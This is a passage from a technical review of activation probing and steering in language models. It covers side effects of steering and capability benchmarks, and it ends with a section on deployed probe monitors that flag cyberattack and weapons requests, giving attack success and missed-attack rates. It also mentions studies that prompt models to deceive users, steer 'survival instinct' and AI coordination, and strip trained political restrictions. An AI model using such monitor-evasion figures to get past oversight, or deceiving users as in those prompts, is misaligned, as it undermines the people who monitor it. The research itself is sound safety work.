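The onion method also works in large networks, which have linear representations, so its success alone does little to show that a network's representations are nonlinear. The evidence for nonlinearity in the small networks is that the onion method works on them and the linear methods fail. Size alone does not explain this failure, because the linear approach worked on equally small networks trained without receiving their own outputs as inputs. A general nonlinear probe for reading the whole sequence at once also failed.

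This is a counterexample to the strong form, but it comes from small networks of an older type on an artificial task. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since they also have to fit many features into limited space, but they did not test this. Using magnitudes this way also suits only memories that a network reads in a fixed order.

### Frequent and rare relations

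Whether a model represents a relation linearly may depend on how often the relation's terms appear together in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they tried to fit one linear formula that turns the activation for the subject ("France") into the activation for the object ("Paris"). They then counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data of two open models, OLMo and GPT-J.

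The average count for a relation correlated strongly with whether a good linear formula existed. Above a certain threshold, such a formula was very likely even early in OLMo's training, so the count seems to matter more than the stage of training. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, the study found linear representations for frequent relations, such as country and capital, but none for rare ones, such as company and chief executive.

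This result fits the theoretical arguments, which assume that a model has learned the right log-odds, which it can hardly do from a few examples. But the evidence is a correlation, and frequency may not be the only relevant difference between these relations, since companies change their chief executives far more often than countries change their capitals. Varying the frequency of one relation in otherwise identical training data would be a better test. For political probes, the result is a reason not to assume that a direction found for well-known American politicians extends to obscure ones.

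### Facts that change sides

All these cases concern how a model stores a concept at one moment. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked whether a probe's readings keep their meaning as a conversation goes on. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and supplied each possible answer to Gemma 3 27B. A logistic regression on the activation at "Yes" or "No" learned to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. Their margin score is

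sum over questions of (probe score of the factual answer − probe score of the non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the probe ranks the wrong answers above the right ones.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples of reversed answers was enough to make the margin negative. The probe might have detected only which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that only factuality could predict the label in both.

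They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. In one, a chatbot talks about being conscious. In the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margins for questions about the topic of the conversation turned negative. The model's own answers changed in the same way:

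| Questions | Accuracy, no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer example because the "factual" answer to whether a model has experiences is open to dispute. Results were similar when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma hardly changed.

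The same probe still worked on general facts, so the factuality direction must have kept much of its meaning while the representations of particular claims moved from one side of it to the other. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is playing a role. The probe may have been measuring "true according to the current role" all along, which is indistinguishable from "true" in short texts without a role.

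These readings come from activations after the answer, so they don't show what caused it. In separate experiments, steering the model in the same way before it answered could have opposite effects at different points in some conversations. The study covers only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions.

### Political personas

A single sentence can have a similar effect. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". Under each persona, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and used the differences between the activations of opposite words to build 33 axes, such as liberal–conservative and good–bad.

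Without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to the liberal end were also closer to the good end (correlation 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to the conservative end were closer to the good end (correlation 0.79). The axes themselves also shifted, with a cosine between "liberal" and "good" of 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. Differences between the two personas were similar across eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84.

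If a persona only added one fixed vector to every activation, that vector would cancel in the differences and the axes would not change. The results rule this out, but the direction for "good" could still be fixed. Suppose the good–bad axis stays at (0, 1) and the liberal–conservative axis starts at (1, 0). If the liberal persona adds some "good" to liberal words and some "bad" to conservative ones, the liberal–conservative axis might become (1, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.37 with "good". The opposite additions might make it (1, −0.5), with a cosine of −0.45. These cosines are close to the measured ones.

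Kozlowski and colleagues also steered the model along one axis, such as soft–hard, while it rated words on another, such as good–bad. Cosines between the axes predicted the side effects on these ratings better when measured under the same persona than under the opposite one, with correlations of 0.59 against 0.44 for the liberal persona and 0.74 against 0.57 for the conservative one. The changes in angle therefore help predict the model's behavior, and a steering vector checked without a persona may have different side effects with one.

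### Probes trained on isolated texts

Kozlowski and colleagues then trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without giving the model a persona. The probes were 94% to 99% accurate on new statements of this kind. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that one probe built on sparse autoencoder features fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

On controversial statements, the same probes gave very different readings depending on the persona. For factual claims that liberals typically endorse, the ordinary linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and below 50% under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives typically approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.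 The assumptions about what each side endorses came from GPT-5-mini. The probes read the last token before the answer, where the persona's effects are strongest, so they may partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

A probe trained on short, isolated texts can therefore fail on contested claims in a long conversation while its accuracy on ordinary facts stays high. Adding ordinary facts to the test set would not reveal the problem. The test set needs contested statements in the conversations and roles where people will use the probe, and the training set probably does too. The same applies to the political probes, since Tam trained hers on single tweets and Kim and colleagues trained theirs on one-sentence prompts.

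If the aim is only to classify a text, it is enough to run the text through the model again without the conversation, so that earlier messages cannot affect the reading. This doesn't show what the model represents during the conversation, because the new run removes that context.

### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all these results and reply that they refute only its strong form, since many concepts still have a direction even if position in a small recurrent network does not. Csordás and colleagues note that Chris Olah, who helped popularise the hypothesis, considers it more important that features are directions than that each has only one dimension. On that view, the weekday circle and the number helix are compatible with the hypothesis, and only the onion representation contradicts it. The conversations and personas are even weaker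 counterexamples, because they mostly show that a probe's label was too simple.

Lee and colleagues object to retreating to the weak form of the hypothesis because nothing could refute it. They add that finding one feature to be linear gives little reason to expect that another is, and that the object of study keeps changing. Researchers replace their language models every few months, whereas physicists can test a hypothesis on the same universe for centuries.

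Researchers can also defend linearity by redefining the feature. A linear probe fails to recover the number of the weekday but recovers the cosine and sine of the day's angle on a seven-day circle. Similarly, a linear probe failed when Othello discs were labelled "black" and "white" but succeeded when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". Such relabelling can be a discovery, but if researchers may keep trying labels until one works, a failed probe can never count against linearity.

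A more useful claim would be one that could turn out to be false, such as that linear probes can read 90% of a list of concepts in a named model and layer, with the list and the permitted error fixed in advance. Nobody knows the true share. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 and found few multi-dimensional features they could interpret beyond days, months and years, but they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

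## Capability after an intervention

Nonlinear concepts and shifting personas make it hard to find the right steering direction, and steering along even the right one changes more than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues found that strong political steering made text incoherent. Milder damage is harder to notice, because a model can write fluently while getting worse at recalling facts or doing arithmetic.

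### How a push reaches other concepts

A push along one direction also shifts every concept whose direction overlaps with it, by the length of the push times the cosine between the two directions. If the push is 20% as long as the activation, a concept whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the push shifts by 6% of the activation's length. The shift along a random direction, with a typical cosine of 0.016, is about 0.3%, so overlap at this strength mainly affects related concepts.

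A second effect reaches perpendicular directions too. In most current models, each attention and feed-forward block works on a copy of the residual stream that the model has first rescaled to a fixed length. If the push is perpendicular to the activation and p times as long, the total length grows by a factor of √(1 + p²), and the rescaling shrinks everything else to match:

remaining share of the other components = 1 / √(1 + p²)

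A push of 20% (p = 0.2) therefore shrinks the other components by about 2%, a push of 50% by 11%, and a push of 100% by 29%. For small pushes, doubling the strength roughly quadruples the shrinkage. The vectors that Tam used for political steering were 15% to 30% of the activation's length, which would shrink the other components by only 1% to 4%.

Both effects appear in the earlier toy example. The activation h = (2, 1, 2) has length 3, and adding v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (2.6, 1.8, 2), with length 3.74. Rescaling this to length 3 gives about (2.08, 1.44, 1.60). The second number rises from 1 to 1.44 because v overlaps with it, while the third falls from 2 to 1.60 even though v has a zero there.

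Projection removal can only take out an activation's existing component along v, while steering can add a vector of any size. If that component's length is a fraction c of the activation's length, removing it multiplies the activation's length by √(1 − c²), and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. The remainder grows by about 0.01% for a random direction, where c is about 0.016, and by only 2% at c = 0.2. Removal does harm mostly by deleting information that later layers need, as in the experiment that erased parts of speech with LEACE.

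*Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage from steering more generally. It assumes that normal activations lie in or near a limited region of activation space, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from that region. If this is right, the size of the move cannot fully predict the harm, because some directions leave the region sooner than others.

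### Which tests notice the damage

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, is a common test for lost ability, but it can miss damage that shows up in perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) compared the two measures. In Qwen-7B, MMLU accuracy stayed flat as steering strength rose to 2, but perplexity increased by 30%. At a strength of 8, perplexity was up 395% and accuracy had fallen to 0.318, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

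The difference makes sense, because a multiple-choice score changes only when a different answer becomes the model's first choice. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score stays the same.

Small errors are more likely to matter in tasks with long answers. Suppose steering adds a 0.1% risk of a fatal error at each token. This barely affects a one-letter answer, but it raises the failure rate of a 100-token solution to a mathematics problem by about 10 percentage points. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) therefore uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written-out solutions, as its main test of ability. It includes MMLU, which it calls "dose-blind", only as a secondary contrast.

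MMLU does detect the damage from some kinds of steering, however. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared its own method with a baseline on MMLU. The two did about equally well when they steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered every token, the model produced fragments of web addresses under the baseline's best settings. A steering strength that is harmless at one position can therefore ruin the output when applied at every position.

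The effect on capability also depends on the kind of knowledge tested. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logical form, regardless of whether the content was believable. Fluency largely survived at the best steering strengths, around 0.4 to 0.6, and dropped significantly only from 0.8. As the strength increased, performance on factual tasks fell sharply, while performance on formal logic often held up better. A vector that suppresses content would be expected to have this effect, but a test of logic alone would have missed it.

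### Steering within a fixed budget

If a researcher tries many steering strengths and reports the best one, the result may be luck. Raj (2026) guarded against this in *How Far Can You Steer?* by fixing every setting before the final test. The study used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

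For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer with the largest effect, testing on questions he had not used to build the vector. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. He then measured ability with MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday event).

Raj tried eight nonzero steering strengths, four in each direction, and set a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on the loss of accuracy. A strength was acceptable only if the lower 95% confidence bound for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. He picked the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or no steering if none helped. He then tested this setting, unchanged, on new questions about both behaviour and ability.

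Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations for each budget. A setting survived if the lower bound on its behavioural effect was above zero and all three benchmarks were again within the budget.

| Loss budget | Combinations with steering | Survived | Share of those with steering | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
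| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the questions used for selection and by 0.124 on the new ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour as intended, but only 9 stayed within the budget. These included 4 of Mistral's 5 settings and none of Llama 2's 3. At the 3-point budget, Qwen2.5 did best, with 12 of its 14 settings staying within the budget.

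### Why a one-point budget is hard to meet

An intervention that does no harm on average can still fail the 1-point budget. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays exactly the same. But with another 1,500 questions, the two kinds of change would probably not balance so neatly. If f is the share of changed answers and n the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

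√(f / n) = √(0.06 / 1,500) ≈ 0.63 percentage points

The lower 95% bound is therefore −1.0 points if one-sided and −1.2 if two-sided, and the harmless intervention fails either way. With the two-sided bound, it would pass only if it changed fewer than about 4% of the answers, or if the test had about 2,300 questions.

Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect such uncertainty. By the same arithmetic, a setting that changes 6% of answers meets the 3-point budget only if its measured loss is below about 1.8 points. The jump from 37.5% to 72.7% therefore reflects, at least in part, the limited precision of a 1,500-question test, as well as the damage from steering.

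The selection rule adds to the failures because it favours the strongest push that still passes. The chosen settings therefore tend to lie close to the limit, and some will have passed by luck. A second set of questions helps catch these, because a setting that passed by luck can fail on new questions. Without a second set, Raj would have reported all 24 settings as safe.

### Was it the direction or the push?

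To check that the behavioural effects came from the learned directions, Raj compared each of the 109 distinct settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind. The first kind was random directions of equal length. The second was derived from the same pairs of answers, with the labels swapped at random in about half the pairs. The third was random directions that changed next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction did.

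The average effect of every kind of control was close to zero. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random direction is as likely to lower a behaviour as to raise it, so the effects cancel out. The spread of the control effects is more informative. In Raj's figures, pooled across the four models, the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls in 96% of settings when the controls were random directions, 84% when they were random directions with matched side effects, and 72% when they used swapped labels.

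In more than a quarter of the settings, at least one of 20 vectors made from scrambled labels did about as well as the real vector or better. One possible reason is that random swaps rarely cancel the true difference completely, and scaling the resulting vector to full length magnifies what remains. Still, most of the learned directions have a specific effect that the size of the push does not explain.

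### Losses outside the budget

Raj found that the settings from the 3-point budget, which protected three benchmarks, still worsened results on two other measures. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 percentage points. Pushes that were larger relative to the typical length of the activations tended to do more harm on both.

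The GSM8K figure is alarming but imprecise. The test had only 64 questions, so each question was worth 1.6 points. If a quarter of the answers changed, the margin of error for one setting would be about 12 points. The confidence interval was entirely below zero for only 14 of the 56 conditions, but this does not show that the other 42 preserved mathematical ability. The average across all conditions is steadier, though it still depends on the same 64 questions.

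Free-form answers exposed other failures. Raj gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and had GPT-5.6 Sol score the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or setting had produced them:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

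Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination made it slightly worse on average, although the same settings had reliably changed the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Raj did not check the scores against human ratings.

Llama 3.1 failed to stop within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. He excluded these prompts before scoring, so the scores in the table leave out the worst outputs. The steering strengths came from the budget that allowed a loss of at most 3 points on the protected benchmarks. A model that fails to stop on 29% of prompts would be unusable in a product, whatever its MMLU score.

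### Predicting side effects

Testing every ability after every intervention takes a lot of time and compute, so it would help to predict which abilities an intervention will damage. The obvious method is to check which directions overlap. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using 67 behaviours, from concision and thoroughness to detecting harmful intent, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B.

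Ong and colleagues could reliably steer 47 to 52 behaviours per model. For each one, they found the range of steering strengths that did not garble the text, then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The researchers fitted a line to the scores to measure how much each behaviour changed with steering strength.

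Steering one behaviour also significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. A researcher who steers for an apparently unrelated trait may therefore mostly be making answers more elaborate or terser, although word count explained at most 19% of the effects.

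The similarity between directions predicted side effects poorly. The ordinary cosine explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several alternatives explained 23%. Raj found much the same when he steered one behaviour and measured another. The cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect, but its size was almost unrelated to the size of the effect (0.04). Kozlowski and colleagues had obtained higher correlations, but for ratings of single words along related axes rather than for whole answers.

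One reason is that side effects are not always mutual. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. A cosine is the same whichever way the pair is ordered, so its sign cannot match both effects in those cases.

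Steering for one behaviour can affect another even when their steering vectors are perpendicular, so a cosine of zero between the vectors does not rule out side effects. For example, suppose steering for behaviour A adds (1, 0) and steering for B adds (0, 1), while later layers read A with the weights (1, −0.5) and B with (0.5, 1). Adding A's vector then raises the reading for B by 0.5, and adding B's vector lowers the reading for A by 0.5.

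Ong and colleagues used this distinction to make better forecasts. On ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a linear formula W that predicts the activation four to five layers later, and a linear probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. The predicted side effect of adding v is

(Wv) · r

The forecast had the right sign for 68% to 78% of the largest predicted effects, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But its rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, whereas repeating the measurements with different prompts gave about 0.8 to 0.9. Such forecasts can help researchers decide what to test first, but they are much too weak to replace the tests.

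The study used a language model judge to score traits and did not measure benchmark performance, so a model could keep its thoroughness score and still make more mistakes. Relying on this judge is another weakness, because blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 selected behaviours, although a second language model agreed with it closely.

### Steering only where it is needed

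If steering always has side effects, a natural remedy is to steer only the activations that need correcting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. System prompts (hidden instructions to the model) told the models to deceive users about their own mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress. The researchers tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering along the weight vector of a logistic regression.

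They compared three rules. The first adds the same vector to every activation. The other two act only if the projection ρ of the activation on the unit direction v is below the boundary m between the two classes:

target rule: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

mirror rule: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The target rule moves every such activation to the same projection s. The mirror rule moves each activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, and with α = 1 the activation lands equally far on the other side. Suppose the boundary is at m = 0 and s = 3. For an activation with a projection of −0.2, the target rule adds 3.2v, while the mirror rule with α = 1 adds 0.4v.

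These results are for Llama at the settings Herbster and colleagues selected. A language model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100.

| Rule | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Same push everywhere | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

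The target rule lowered MMLU scores by 16 points for honesty but only 4 for compassion. The drop was larger for honesty because, on Llama, ordinary text such as exam questions often falls on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary or close to it, so the rule pushes many activations that need no correction. On Qwen, the same rule preserved ability under honesty steering. A conditional rule relies on its probe to select which activations to change, and a probe that perfectly separates honest from dishonest answers may still put neutral text on the dishonest side.

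The mirror rule looks best, though the evidence is stronger for compassion than for honesty. On compassion, it came within 7 points of the other two rules and barely lowered the MMLU score. On honesty, it lowered the MMLU score far less but also restored much less honesty. That comparison is not quite fair, because a weaker version of the target rule might have achieved a similar balance.

A fluency check would not have revealed this drop in capability. With honesty steering, the model scored 87 to 89 for coherence under all three rules, compared with 95 when it was unsteered and given an honest prompt. Herbster and colleagues had chosen settings that kept at least 90% of that coherence, and the target rule met this threshold even though it cut the model's MMLU score by a fifth.

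The loss also complicates their result in Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty, saying the methods work "without measurable capability loss". But the target rule lowered MMLU scores, so its impostors may simply have played worse. The result for the mirror rule is more convincing.

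Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a gentler rule to keep a model in its usual role. They had models answer questions as 275 characters, such as a poet or a pirate, and subtracted the average activation for these roles from the average for the default assistant. Activation capping then keeps the projection on the resulting direction v from falling below a threshold τ:

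h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) × v

If τ is 2, the formula adds 1.5v to an activation whose projection is 0.5 and leaves one whose projection is 3 unchanged. This is the target rule with the target set at the threshold, so an activation just below the threshold moves only slightly. These small shifts matter because the chosen threshold was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so capping must alter many harmless activations too.

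Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. They saw no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

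This is the most encouraging result here, but Lu and colleagues compared many layer ranges and thresholds on the same benchmarks they reported, so the best combination's score is probably partly due to luck. They also added up the percentage changes across benchmarks when comparing settings, so a gain on one test could offset a loss on another. Rerunning the chosen settings on new questions would show how much of the result remains. The result also does not carry over to projection removal, which would set the projection to zero in every text, including those that capping leaves unchanged.

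### What "no degradation" has to specify

The first requirement is to show that an intervention has its intended effect, because an intervention that preserves capability is uninteresting if it does nothing else. Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) is a case study in mitigating social biases, cited by later work such as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods. *Beyond Bias Scores* describes how the scores in such studies can improve for the wrong reason. If a test allows the answer "unknown", steering can lower measured bias by making the model abstain more often, without changing which group it favours when it does answer. Abstention accounted for over half of the change in measured bias in 17% of 99 configurations, although its median share was 4%. A political test with a "neutral" option could mislead in the same way, so a study should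 report the abstention rate separately.

A claim about capability after an intervention should state the intervention's layer, token positions and strength, with strength measured relative to the typical length of an activation. A multiplier of 2 means little on its own, because vectors and activations differ in length between layers and models. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average activation length at that layer, so strengths can be compared across layers and models. The claim should also compare the modified model with the original, a comparison missing from the study of frozen political neurons.

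A capability claim should name its benchmarks, and at least one should require long answers. A claim based on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag applies to those three tests, not to mathematics. Free-form text needs a separate check for repetition, contradictions and answers that never end, preferably over several turns. In ten-turn compassion experiments, Herbster and colleagues found a change that a single answer would not have shown. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% when they added the same push everywhere, but stayed stable with the mirror rule.

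Every result also needs a margin of error. "No significant loss" on 64 questions is compatible with a large loss, so a study should state the largest loss that its data cannot rule out. It should do the same for rare failures, such as answers that never end. If none of 24 answers fails this way, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers without a failure.

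Finally, the reported figures must come from questions that were not used to choose the direction, layer or strength. A hypothetical claim about political steering that met these standards might read: "A push of 10% of the activation's length, applied at layer 16 on every generated token, halved the measured slant without increasing abstentions. On 1,500 unused MMLU questions, accuracy changed by −0.3 points (95% interval −1.5 to 0.9)." The claim would also include the corresponding figures for GSM8K and the fact that all 300 free-form answers ended normally.

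## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used open models that researchers could run themselves. Google and Anthropic have also published figures on probes that monitor their commercial models, and several companies say they have removed political restrictions from Chinese models. The edits that remove these restrictions change what the model computes, while the probes only read activations and harm users mainly through false alarms.

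### Monitoring Gemini for cyberattacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind team trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The team trained the probes below only on short inputs. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens. The probe selected for further experiments passes each activation through a small nonlinear network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. The last column gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompt.

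| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

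The linear probe works fairly well on short prompts but misses nearly every attack in long ones, which can run to about a million tokens. This is mainly because it averages scores across tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1, the average is 2 in a 200-token prompt but about −1 in a 900,000-token prompt.

Keeping the highest score instead causes more false alarms. If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 900,000 independent windows has a 59% chance of at least one. A linear probe trained in the same way but scored by its highest running average missed only 1.7% of long attacks. However, it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The probe's direction was evidently still useful on long inputs, and the difficulty was in combining its scores. Training another type of probe on long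 prompts also worked, but raised the training cost 22-fold.

The team's overall error rate is 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the rate can be low even though the probe misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns.

The weighting makes sense because attacks are rare. If 100 of a million short prompts were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Nearly 99% of its alarms would be wrong, so blocking every flagged prompt would be a poor policy. The team therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error overlap.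 The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

These results come from test sets, not live traffic. The team says they informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

### Monitoring Claude for weapons

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic independently arrived at a very similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads all of Claude's layers and updates its score as Claude writes. The system sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores.

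The probe needs little compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to compute.

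About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeeded against the probe when it was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The test cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it does not cover the very long inputs that caused problems for the Gemini probes.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Even if every flag was wrong, harmless users would have lost at most one exchange in 2,000. These figures don't measure how many attacks the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

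Testers invited by Anthropic found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to attack its new system, which uses probes, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system without them. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The new system certainly takes much less compute and is probably at least as robust, but these counts are too small to establish that it is harder to break.

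Neither company's results tell us whether its model uses the directions that the probes read.

### Where political restrictions sit

A developer can restrict a model by training it to avoid certain topics or by filtering its inputs and outputs on a server. Editing directions or weights can undo only the trained restrictions. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable weights, has both kinds of restriction. Its official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan.

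Audits give different impressions of how much a model's weights and its host's filters each contribute to its restrictions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 deviated from a set of mostly Western models in all ten categories, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On American politics, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Yet *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that traced R1's restrictions to the weights. A test of an edited model therefore has to run the original and edited versions on the same host with the same filters.

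The filters can have a large effect on compliance. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested models on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving such claims. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, compliance fell by 64 percentage points. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, which could account for up to 27.5 of those points, and changing Kimi's activations would not affect that part of the drop.

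Probes can easily find political content inside a model, but a restriction on that content is much harder to find. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* trained probes on five topics that are sensitive in China and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 94% to 100% across eight models. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a Western comparison model, scored 99%, which shows that probes can detect these topics even in a model that does not avoid them.

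In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, the probe worked best at layer 8 of 36. For the 9-billion-parameter version, the paper gives layer 24 as the best but lists only 16 layers, so at least one number must be wrong. The choice of best layer is also uncertain because it was made using the same 48 prompts that were used to measure the reported accuracy.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to finding a restriction by training one version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce another version's activations on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects, but the activations stayed far apart on topics sensitive in China. This is evidence of a difference specific to those topics, but it doesn't show which behaviour the difference produces.

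### Three altered versions of DeepSeek

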